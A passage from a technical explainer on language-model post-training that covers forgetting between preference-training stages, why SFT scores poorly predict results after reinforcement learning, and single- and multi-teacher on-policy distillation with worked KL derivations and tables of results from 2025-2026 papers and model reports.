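The paper focuses on the change between the first two columns, which ranges from a loss of 10.7 points to a gain of 2.7. It concludes that whether a model forgets depends on how the two preferences are related and how strong their training signals are. In HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness to 38.1%, below the original model's score, while in UltraFeedback, training on instruction following alone raised honesty to 84.3%.

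The last two columns matter more for the question of order. They are very similar, with the final score for each preference differing by at most 3.8 points between the two orders. The preference trained second scores higher in six of the eight rows, which hints at a small advantage for the most recent stage. With one training run per order and roughly 400 to 1,000 test pairs per preference, chance could explain much of that advantage.

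These results are close to the ideal case, in which the scaled rewards add. If two rewards partly conflict, training on the second lowers the score on the first in either order, which looks like forgetting when measured stage by stage. The averages also hide gains and losses on individual pairs. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved although the average fell, and the pairs that the model had been most confident about declined the most.

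The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two objectives to check for direct conflict. It ranged from −0.007 to 0.028, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means perpendicular. Later training therefore did not directly oppose the earlier preference, even where the score fell by 10 points. The measurements cover only a small set of added weights at a few steps, so they can't rule out conflict elsewhere in training.

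### When a better SFT score leads to a worse final model

Most developers keep SFT before reinforcement learning and continue from the SFT model with the best test scores. Kang and colleagues showed that these scores can poorly predict the final result. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving for four passes over its SFT data, but passes beyond the second did not raise its score after reinforcement learning. For a Qwen3 model, SFT raised the immediate score well above the base model's, but reinforcement learning then gave worse results than when it was applied directly to the base model.

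More passes can help when the amount of SFT computation is fixed. Two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. These mixed results may help explain why published advice conflicts. Kang and colleagues note that the DeepSeek-R1 report calls an initial SFT stage necessary, while the Llama 4 report warns that too much SFT can limit what reinforcement learning achieves.

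A high SFT score can mislead even when every assumption of the ideal case holds, because the result of the later stage depends on how successes are spread across problems, which an average doesn't show. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 20% of the time. The first scores 50% and the second 20%. With $\beta=0.2$, an ideal reinforcement learning stage multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 148 on each problem. The second model then reaches 97%, while the first stays at 50%.

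Limited sampling adds to the effect. With groups of eight responses, the second model has an 83% chance of producing at least one correct answer to each problem, so GRPO usually has one to reinforce. GRPO learns nothing from the first model, because its eight responses to any problem are either all right or all wrong. Kang and colleagues raised the explained variation by up to 50 percentage points with their two better predictors, loss on unseen examples and success within many attempts. They advise developers not to run reinforcement learning on any SFT model that has both a lower score and a higher loss on unseen examples than another candidate.

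## Distillation from one teacher

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities or from text the teacher generated. How much it learns depends on how well the teacher suits the student as well as on how good the teacher is. The strongest model therefore isn't always the best teacher, just as the model with the best score after SFT isn't always the best one to continue training from.

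### Soft targets

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to compress large classifiers into ones small enough to run with little computation. Training a student network on a trained network's probabilities, called soft targets, gives it more information per picture than training it on ordinary labels. For a picture of a BMW, the label gives only the correct class, while the probabilities also show that a BMW is far more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot.

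A good teacher is usually so confident that the wrong answers get almost no probability and barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the network's raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose the scores are 10 for BMW, 3 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.000006. At $T=5$ they are 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07. The student trains at the high temperature and uses $T=1$ afterwards.

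On a test of handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 errors and a smaller student trained only on labels made 146. Adding the teacher's soft targets cut the student's errors to 74. In another experiment, the student's training data contained no 3s. Once its bias against answering "3" was corrected, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could have learned about them only from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits.

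### Learning from the teacher's text

A teacher model's next-token probabilities give the student a soft target at every position. A developer who has only the teacher's text usually trains the student on it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT minimises the forward KL divergence between the distribution that produced the text and the student's, so enough samples from the teacher convey the same distribution as its probabilities. DeepSeek-AI used this method to distil R1 into smaller Qwen and Llama models, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

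This training is off-policy, so the student never practises continuing its own text. Researchers call this problem exposure bias, and it gets worse as responses get longer. Suppose the student has a 0.1% chance at each token of making a mistake that the teacher would never make. It then has a 37% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without such a mistake, and less than a 1% chance of writing 5,000. *KDRL* (2025) notes that reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write long responses.

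In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) had the student write the training text and used the teacher's probabilities on that text as targets. Their students had 77 to 800 million parameters and their teacher about 3 billion. The method's average improvement over the starting student was 2.1 times that of earlier distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. The students had already been through SFT, because the method needs a student that writes well enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful.

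### Forward and reverse KL in distillation

Forward KL is KL(teacher ‖ student), and reverse KL is KL(student ‖ teacher). Both are zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, so with enough capacity and perfect training the choice wouldn't matter. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these conditions rarely hold for language models. When the student can't match the teacher exactly, the two divergences favour different approximations.

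Suppose a teacher proves a theorem by induction 49% of the time, by contradiction 49% of the time, and muddles the two methods 2% of the time. A small student can either learn one method well or use both and often confuse them.

| | Induction | Contradiction | Muddle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Student that spreads | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
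| Student that concentrates | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that spreads its probability across proof methods, even though a third of its proofs are muddled, because forward KL heavily penalises neglecting proof by contradiction. Reverse KL heavily penalises the frequent muddled proofs but hardly penalises leaving out contradiction.

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, chose reverse KL so that small students would avoid text that the teacher would almost never write. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best divergence depended on the task, and that reverse KL made the outputs less varied. The choice of divergence is also separate from whether the student writes the training text. For example, Agarwal and colleagues used forward KL to train on-policy students for summarisation and arithmetic.

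### On-policy distillation, step by step

The version of on-policy distillation (OPD) that most developers now use combines the student's own text with reverse KL:

1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability it gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher processes each finished or partial response in a single pass, which yields its own probability for every token. The teacher writes nothing.
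3. Each token $y_t$ receives an advantage, $A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student.
4. A training step makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The updated student then writes new responses.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.6, the advantage is 1.10. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. The average advantage over tokens sampled from the student equals minus the reverse KL, so one sampled token gives a noisy but unbiased estimate. Some implementations compare the two models' probabilities for several likely tokens or the whole vocabulary at each position, which reduces the noise but takes more memory.

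Thinking Machines illustrates the scoring with a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as an arithmetic problem. The tokens that started the mistaken lines of reasoning received the heaviest penalties, while the wrong final answer received none because it was predictable from the preceding text.

A low reverse KL always means that the teacher considers the student's behaviour likely, and Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable" in this sense. But a teacher can give high probability to bad text. Gu and colleagues found that small students sometimes earned high scores by repeating phrases, perhaps because a repeated phrase makes another repetition easy to predict. Their original objective, which added up the rewards of all later tokens, also favoured short and even empty responses. They fixed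 these problems by sampling partly from the teacher and adjusting for length.

### A reward for every token

GRPO gives every token of a 5,000-token response the same advantage, which depends on whether the final answer was right, whereas OPD gives each token its own advantage. According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning provides a fixed number of bits of information per response, while distillation provides an amount that grows with the response's length.

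The two objectives are otherwise closely related. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that OPD is equivalent to reinforcement learning with reward $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and a KL penalty of $\beta=1$, whatever reference model one chooses. Putting this reward into the formula for an ideal reward stage gives

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)=\pi_T.$$

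The reference model cancels out, so an ideal OPD run ends with the teacher's distribution and keeps nothing of the student's earlier stages, just as an ideal SFT run ends with the demonstrators' distribution. Yang and colleagues also tried multiplying the reward by a factor $\lambda>1$, which pushes the student past the teacher. If the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, a student trained with $\lambda=1.25$ ideally gives it 0.70. Scaling the reward this way beat ordinary OPD across a range of teacher and student sizes.

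OPD reportedly takes much less compute than reinforcement learning or SFT. Thinking Machines cites results for Qwen3 in which a student started at 55.0% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while OPD raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In Thinking Machines' own replication, SFT on 400,000 prompts brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 60%, and about 150 steps of OPD then brought it to 70%. By extrapolation, reaching 70% with SFT alone would have taken about 2 million prompts. That would require 9 times as much compute as OPD if the teacher's responses already existed, and about 30 times as much if the developer had to generate them.

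In a third comparison, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original model. Distillation matched the teacher in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less compute. Copying a skill therefore takes much less compute than discovering it. But the teacher existed only because of the reinforcement learning run, so the savings are greatest when one teacher can train many students.

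The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B on ordinary chat prompts then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company score to 41%. A student that matched the original model exactly would have lost the new knowledge, but the chat prompts had nothing to do with the documents. According to Hugging Face, GLM-5's training includes a similar final pass to recover skills lost during successive stages of reinforcement learning.

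### When a larger teacher teaches less

*Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* is the most detailed study of how distillation interacts with other training stages. In it, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled three Qwen3 base models from three larger post-trained Qwen3 models, using mathematics prompts. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, before distillation and after 200 steps.

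| Student | Before | 8B teacher | 14B teacher | 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.3 | 14.3 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| 1.7B | 10.8 | 23.0 | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| 4B | 18.9 | 32.7 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| Teacher's own accuracy | – | 40.1 | 42.1 | 42.8 |

No student did best with the largest teacher. The 4B student reached 32.7% with the 8B teacher and 29.3% with the 32B teacher, a difference much larger than the variation among three runs. The smaller students had only one run per teacher.

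The teachers differed much more in size than in accuracy, so students had little more to learn from the 32B model. The students' best scores during training also varied less between teachers than their final scores did. The 4B student peaked at 33.4% with the 8B teacher, 33.5% with the 14B and, judging by the overall average, about 32.8% with the 32B. Most of the smaller teacher's advantage therefore comes from the student keeping more of its early gains. Across all nine runs with this student, accuracy averaged 33.1% at step 40, 27.9% at step 100 and 30.4% at step 200, although reverse KL between student and teacher stayed well below its starting value.

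The ranking of teachers also depends on the test. After 260 steps, the 4B student did best on all six mathematics benchmarks with the 8B teacher, but on the science benchmark it scored 21.1% with the 8B teacher and 27.7% with the 14B. When the researchers added three more science tests, the 14B teacher produced the best overall average.

Acikgoz and colleagues measured how well a teacher and student fit by calculating the share of the untrained student's tokens that get a positive advantage. For the 4B student, it was 55% with the 8B teacher and 33% with the 32B teacher. A negative advantage makes the student less likely to write a token but doesn't identify a better one, so a low share means less usable guidance. In this experiment, the share always fell as the teacher grew, so using it to choose a teacher worked no better than always choosing the smallest.

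### Why the fit matters

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions for successful distillation. The teacher and student should reason in similar ways, and the teacher should have capabilities the student hasn't already gained from similar training. The paper compares two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores. A base-model student learned more from the teacher made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. That teacher's most likely tokens also overlapped more with the student's.

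Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*. When they made the teacher by applying reinforcement learning to the student itself, distillation closed 71% and 77% of the accuracy gap in two settings. With five larger teachers, it closed only 13% to 48%, and the loss stopped falling early. The best of the five had received extra reinforcement learning. Without it, distillation from the same teacher closed 14% of the gap instead of 48%, which supports the idea that new knowledge matters.

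A calculation by Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, helps explain why distance is a problem. If the student gives a sampled token probability $p$, a small step of size $\eta$ changes that probability by between one and two times

$$\eta\,|A_t|\,p(1-p)^2.$$

With only two possible tokens, the change is exactly twice this amount. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.3, sampling it once raises the student's probability by about $0.32\eta$. If the student gives it 0.001, the advantage is six times as large, but the rise is only about $0.014\eta$, and the student samples the token only once in a thousand tries. The student therefore learns most slowly where its probability is furthest below the teacher's.

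Because tokens share weights, their updates affect one another. Zhang and colleagues found that when many tokens contributed to an update, a token's probability moved in the direction of its advantage only about half the time. In one teacher-student pair, the student ended its responses with a marker that the teacher almost never used. The penalty on that marker accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 tokens had on one another. Training suppressed the student's marker without teaching the student to use the teacher's, so the student kept generating text and its responses became repetitive. The two models still agreed closely on the repetitive text, so their agreement did not reveal the problem.

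Forward KL can raise the probability of a token that the student never samples. Zhang and colleagues switched to it wherever the student gave too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. This raised average accuracy on mathematics by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

### Preparing the student

SFT on the teacher's text before OPD should help for the same reason, since it also uses forward KL. Acikgoz and colleagues tested this with the 4B student and the 14B teacher, varying the number of SFT steps on the teacher's correct solutions.

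| SFT steps | After SFT | After 200 steps of OPD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9 | 29.2 |
| 25 | 30.7 | 29.2 |
| 75 | 31.3 | 34.7 |
| 150 | 33.4 | 35.3 |
| 250 | 33.8 | 35.1 |
| 348 | 33.9 | 34.5 |

An SFT warm-up of 75 to 150 steps gave nearly all the benefit and mostly prevented the later loss of accuracy. But 150 steps of SFT alone beat the final score of OPD alone, so the SFT directly accounts for much of the combined result.

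Warm-ups don't always work. Zhao and colleagues tried one with two student–teacher pairs that had done badly. One pair finished at 40.2% with the warm-up and 42.7% without it, and the other at 22.6% with it and 22.7% without it. Their students had already been through post-training, whereas Acikgoz and colleagues started from a base model. A student that has already learned an assistant's way of answering may have less to gain from another round of SFT.

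The result was very different with reinforcement learning, which raised the same 4B student from 18.9% to 38.5%, close to the 14B teacher's 42.1%. Distillation from that teacher then lowered the score to 28.4%. The student would have finished at about 29.2% without reinforcement learning, so distillation overwrote nearly all of the gain from that stage.

The ideal formula partly predicts this, because nothing in the OPD objective keeps an earlier reward from falling. But a perfect copy of the teacher would have scored 42.1%. The student apparently lost its own way of solving problems as it moved towards the teacher, but did not learn to use the teacher's equally well.

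Li and colleagues also found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning fell back almost exactly to its earlier score when they distilled it from its own earlier checkpoint. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family caused nearly the same decline, even though it scored slightly higher than the student.

A stage can therefore improve a model and still make the next stage less useful. Before distillation, the student scored 38.5% after reinforcement learning and 31.3% after 75 steps of SFT. Distillation then lowered the first score by 10 points and raised the second by more than 3. The benefit of distillation depends on how the teacher rates the text the student writes, which the student's score beforehand does not measure.

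### Preparing the teacher

Reinforcement learning is much more useful when applied to the teacher. Acikgoz and colleagues used it to raise the 14B teacher's accuracy from 42% to about 57%, and distilled a new 4B student from each of several checkpoints. The students' best scores rose from about 34% with the original teacher to between 41% and 44% with the later checkpoints, and stopped improving when the teacher did. Across checkpoints, students closed roughly 60% of the gap between their starting accuracy and the teacher's. Fine-tuning the teacher on its own correct solutions instead didn't make it more accurate, and its students barely improved.

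They then combined the trained teacher with a 75-step SFT warm-up on its solutions:

| Preparation | Accuracy after 200 steps of OPD |
|---|---|
| None | 29.2% |
| SFT warm-up for the student | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning for the teacher | 42.2% |
| Both | 43.8% |

Combining the two preparations works better than either alone, but their gains overlap. The warm-up adds 6.1 points with the original teacher and only 1.6 with the improved one. The comparison uses the same number of distillation steps for each run but doesn't count the resources used for preparation. The 29.2% baseline matches the result from the experiment on teacher size, which limited training responses to 4,096 tokens, while the listed settings for the prepared runs allow 8,192. If the baseline came from that experiment, longer responses may explain some of the improvement.

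### Distillation before reinforcement learning

Distillation works better before reinforcement learning than after it. Acikgoz and colleagues trained some copies of the 4B student with OPD and others with SFT on the same teacher's solutions, using nearly the same prompts. The SFT group was slightly more accurate on average at that point. After 260 steps of identical reinforcement learning, the OPD group scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, and the SFT group between 33.4% and 36.8%. The OPD models were still improving, while the SFT models had largely stopped improving by step 100.

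OPD models also finished ahead with two smaller students, though they started ahead there too. The OPD and SFT models overlapped in how varied their outputs were, and some SFT models had more variety but still finished lower, so having more varied outputs to explore probably does not explain OPD's lead. A more plausible explanation is that OPD corrects the student on its own text, which reinforcement learning also trains it on. However, OPD used four responses per prompt and SFT used one, so the OPD models also trained on more text.

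The length of the distillation stage also mattered. The best final result, 43.1%, came from a student whose OPD stage ended after 50 steps, when its accuracy was highest. Students trained with OPD for longer became less accurate, and reached only 38.5% to 40.8% after reinforcement learning.

With the same student and teacher, distillation followed by reinforcement learning reached up to 43.1%, while the reverse order ended at 28.4%. Each method used different prompts in the two sequences, and the sequences differed in length, so the 15-point gap can't be attributed to order alone. But its direction fits the ideal formulas, in which a reward stage builds on the model it starts from, whereas distillation replaces that model's behaviour with the teacher's. A developer who wants to keep the gains from reinforcement learning can run it last or use a teacher that already has those gains. Many of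 the 2026 recipes take the second approach, with a separate teacher for each domain.

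## Distillation from several teachers into one student

A student trained by on-policy distillation (OPD) from one teacher ideally becomes a copy of that teacher. If a developer instead uses several teachers, such as specialists in mathematics, coding and conversation, any two of them may respond differently to the same prompt, so the student has no single model to copy. What it learns then depends on how the training objective combines the teachers' probabilities.

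### When teachers disagree on the same prompt

Suppose teachers $p_1,\dots,p_n$ all score the same prompt, and the developer gives teacher $i$ a weight $w_i$, with weights that sum to 1. Call the student's distribution $q$. With forward KL, the total loss is

$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q)=\sum_i w_i\sum_y p_i(y)\log p_i(y)-\sum_y\Big(\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y)\Big)\log q(y).$$

Only the second term depends on the student, and it depends on the teachers only through their weighted average, $\bar p(y)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y)$, so the loss equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$ plus a constant. The best student is therefore $\bar p$, the weighted arithmetic mean of the teachers.

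With reverse KL, the loss is

$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_i)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}}.$$

As in the derivation for RLHF, dividing the denominator by its sum $Z$ gives a distribution:

$$g(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i},\qquad \sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,g)-\log Z.$$

The best student is now $g$, the teachers' normalised geometric mean.

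If two equally weighted teachers assign probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) to two possible answers, the arithmetic mean is (0.55, 0.45). The geometric means are $\sqrt{0.9\times0.2}\approx0.424$ and $\sqrt{0.1\times0.8}\approx0.283$, and dividing both by their sum, $Z\approx0.707$, gives (0.6, 0.4). Each teacher has a clear preference, but a student that matches either average is close to indifferent. The reverse KL loss also never falls below $-\ln Z\approx0.35$.

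With more than two possible answers, the geometric mean can favour one that neither teacher usually gives. Suppose a user makes a borderline request. One teacher helps with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.001, the other does the opposite, and each gives a vague half-answer with the remaining probability of 0.099. A student at the arithmetic mean helps 45% of the time, refuses 45% of the time and gives the half-answer 10% of the time. It is inconsistent, but it usually gives one of the teachers' preferred responses. A student at the geometric mean gives the half-answer 62% of the time, because multiplying probabilities penalises any response that one teacher almost never gives, which makes the response that both occasionally give the most likely.

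The same results hold for each next-token choice, given the text so far. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) defines its objective as a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, one for each specialist. According to DeepSeek-AI, the student learns from the specialist relevant to the task, such as the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems, so the weights in effect depend on the prompt. If every specialist scored every prompt instead, the ideal student would be their geometric mean.

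### One teacher per prompt

Most developers send each prompt to a single teacher. If $d(x)$ is the domain of prompt $x$, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{d(x)}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

and an ideal student can bring it to zero by copying the right teacher on every prompt. No compromise is necessary, because no prompt has two targets.

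But the domains still share one set of weights, so training on one can interfere with another. In *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried to restore the general skills of Qwen3 models that they had specialised in role-play or medical questions, without losing the speciality. The original model acted as teacher on general prompts and the specialised model on domain prompts. Although each prompt had only one teacher, the gradients from the two groups of prompts mostly had negative dot products during training, so a step on one group tended to raise the loss on the other.

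Their remedy alternates three steps on general prompts with one on domain prompts. In the role-play experiment, it raised the average score on general benchmarks from 43.8 with ordinary training to 49.1, still below the original model's 53.4. The role-play score also rose, from 42.9 to 45.0. Alternation may account for only part of the gain, because the method also selects the prompts with the largest gaps between teacher and student and doubles the general teacher's signal.

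Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, found little conflict between teachers in a more typical setting. They trained specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following from one 3-billion-parameter model, and had all three score every token the student wrote. The difference between the highest and lowest log-probability the teachers gave a token averaged 0.126, and it exceeded 1 (a 2.7-fold ratio of probabilities) for only 0.62% of tokens. Leaving the tokens on which the teachers disagreed most out of the loss lowered the final score by 0.5 to 0.75 points.

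This measurement doesn't contradict the result from Chen and colleagues, because it compares teachers on the same text, whereas they compared gradients from different prompts. Their teachers also differed more, since specialisation had made one diverge from the other. But even with teachers that mostly agreed, sharing one set of weights lowered the average score. A single student trained on all three domains averaged 28.1 points, while three separate students, each with one teacher, averaged 31.6.

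### The algorithm

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) usually goes as follows:

1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on data from all domains, then makes a copy for each specialist.
2. Each specialist goes through further SFT, reinforcement learning or both, using only the data and rewards of its own domain. It may get worse at everything else.
3. The student starts from the shared SFT model or a later general checkpoint.
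4. The software draws a batch of prompts from all domains. Each prompt has a domain label, and the label determines the teacher.
5. The student writes a response, and the chosen teacher scores every token as in ordinary OPD.
6. The software averages the signals, applying any weights for the domains, and updates the student. It then returns to step 4.

Choosing a teacher by domain label is crude, because a prompt can belong to two domains, as when a distressed user asks a coding question. *MOPD-Router* (2026) notes that most implementations still assign whole prompts by label, though one method for images and text chooses between teachers at each token according to their confidence.

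Developers also disagree about whether to add a reward for correct answers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes adding one by default, with a weight $\alpha$. The teacher then plays the part of the reference model in RLHF, and the ideal student is

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_T\,e^{\alpha r}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a student whose teacher is right 60% of the time should end up right about 80% of the time. The reward can thus make the student better than its teacher.

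Upstage, the Korean company behind Solar Open 2, deliberately omitted rewards when distilling its specialists into one student. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, the specialists have already been trained on such rewards, so adding them again is largely redundant. Without a reward, the student also has no reward flaws to exploit and doesn't need to write several responses to each prompt so that their scores can be compared. If a reward would have required eight responses per prompt, each training step can instead cover eight times as many prompts with the same amount of generated text.

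### One sampled token or the whole vocabulary

The basic OPD signal is noisy because it compares teacher and student only on the token the student wrote. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The signal is −1.10 if the student writes the first token, +0.85 if it writes the second, and 0 if it writes the third. The average is about −0.4, but a single sample can have the opposite sign.

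A full-vocabulary loss computes the sum directly:

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}.$$

Every update then lowers the first token's probability and raises the second's, whichever one the student sampled. MiMo-V2-Flash uses the sampled-token version. DeepSeek-AI found that this version made the gradients noisy and often made training unstable, so it used the full vocabulary for DeepSeek-V4.

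The main difficulty is memory, because storing a teacher's scores for all 196,608 tokens in Solar Open 2's vocabulary, at every position in a single small batch, would take about 26 GB. The training software instead receives the 4,096 numbers that the teacher's last layer produces at each position and rebuilds the scores from them in small blocks. DeepSeek-V4 and Beam, a model from the company Reflection, use similar methods. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, full-vocabulary distillation takes roughly as long to run as sampled-token distillation.

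For Beam, the full-vocabulary loss has the added advantage of comparing the student and teacher even on tokens the student can't sample. The software excludes very unlikely tokens when the student writes, to avoid derailing the response, so a sampled-token loss would never compare the models on them.

Other developers compare only some of the tokens. Gao and colleagues use the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes using the teacher's top 32 and grouping the rest into one category, with forward KL instead of reverse KL. Since each response has only one teacher, forward and reverse KL have the same ideal result, and the arithmetic mean does not apply.

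### How response length shifts the balance between teachers

A developer usually controls how many prompts each teacher gets. How much each teacher influences the student also depends on how the software averages the loss. If it averages over all tokens in a batch, a domain with $n_d$ prompts and an average response length of $L_d$ has the share

$$s_d=\frac{n_d L_d}{\sum_j n_j L_j}.$$

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, 20.3% of the prompts were for instruction following. Responses to these prompts averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and code, so they supplied only 0.99% of the tokens. The table shows the resulting average benchmark scores, rounded to whole points.

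| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 18 | 18 | 41 |
| Each domain's teacher | 24 | 22 | 51 |
| Separate student for each domain | 23 | 22 | 50 |
| One student, ordinary MOPD | 21 | 19 | 44 |
| One student, MOPD with corrections | 22 | 22 | 50 |

Instruction following lost the most when the three domains shared a student. The first correction multiplies each domain's loss by the domain's intended share divided by its actual share of tokens. To give each domain a third, it multiplies the instruction-following loss by 32.7 and the other two by about 0.7. This correction alone raised the overall score by 1.17 points, and nearly all of the gain came from instruction following.

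Giving each teacher an equal share of tokens doesn't keep their influence equal for long, because the signal on each token shrinks as the student approaches its teacher. Within 25 steps, instruction following fell from 49% of the total signal to about 9%, while code rose from 40% to 64%. Giving more weight to domains with weak signals is a poor fix, because a weak signal often means that the student has nearly finished learning from that teacher. The extra weight weakens the signal further, which raises the weight again, and a run with this rule collapsed at step 74.

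The second correction therefore gives more weight to domains with larger remaining gaps. The third applies when a run makes several updates from one batch of responses. It recalculates the student's probabilities before each update so that the signal reflects the current student. With all three corrections, the student recovered 83.4% of the teachers' average gain over the starting model, up from 35.6%. The study used only one student model, so other models may need different weights.

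A large gap can also mean that the student is unable to match its teacher, in which case extra weight is wasted. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method called D³-MOPD. To account for this, it chooses domains based on both the size of the remaining gap and how fast it is closing, with a minimum share for each domain.

MiMo-V2-Flash averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, which keeps long responses from dominating. In a batch with one response of 10,000 tokens and one of 400, the short response counts for half of the loss, whereas averaging over all tokens would give it about 4%. Beam averages over all tokens, so if its agentic tasks produce longer responses than its conversations, as seems likely, the agentic teacher has more influence than its share of the prompts suggests. Two developers with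 the same prompts and teachers could therefore train quite different students without realizing that the averaging method caused the difference.

### How the 2026 pipelines differ

| Model | Teachers | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Reinforcement learning specialists, SFT models and the student itself | Adds a reward for good outcomes |
| GLM-5 | Final checkpoints of earlier training stages | Repairs losses from successive stages |
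| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Replaces reinforcement learning on mixed domains |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten specialists | Repeats the cycle with new teachers |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialists | Uses no reward, and one response per prompt |
| Beam | An agentic and an alignment expert | Assigns some responses to a teacher at random |

Developers divide skills among teachers in very different ways. Solar Open 2 has three specialists for reasoning, five for agents and tools, and four for preference and alignment. The last four cover instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention (declining to answer when unsure). Separating abstention makes sense because a reward for correct answers can encourage guessing. DeepSeek-V4 even has separate specialists for how long the model should think, trained with different length limits and penalties that would be hard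 to combine in a single reinforcement learning run.

The number of teachers has also grown. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes more than 40, some with architectures different from the student's. Its developers monitor the student's abilities during training and may change the data mixture or the active teachers in response. Not all teachers need reinforcement learning. *Motif 3* (2026) describes six teachers trained with it and a seventh, for software engineering, trained only with SFT.

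Beam has two teachers. The agentic expert supervises mathematics, science, coding and search, and the alignment expert supervises conversation, safety and questions about the model's identity. For instruction following and questions about long documents, the software picks one of the two at random for each response, with equal probability. In expectation, this gives the sum of reverse KL divergences from the start of this section, so the ideal student is again the geometric mean of the two teachers.

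That compromise did not visibly lower Beam's scores. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, the agentic expert scored 66.3, the alignment expert 78.0 and the student 78.7. A student trained this way need not score between its teachers. If the teachers make different mistakes, the geometric mean of their probabilities favours answers to which both assign a reasonable probability, and those may be right more often.

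Choosing teachers by domain can also teach the student to act like two separate models, switching between them based on how the prompt looks. Reflection calls this "split-braining" and tested for it by placing hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. Reasoning did not get significantly worse, but the model sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger conversational cues before it behaved like the alignment expert. The student therefore seems to keep some of the agentic teacher's habits on prompts where it should follow the alignment expert.

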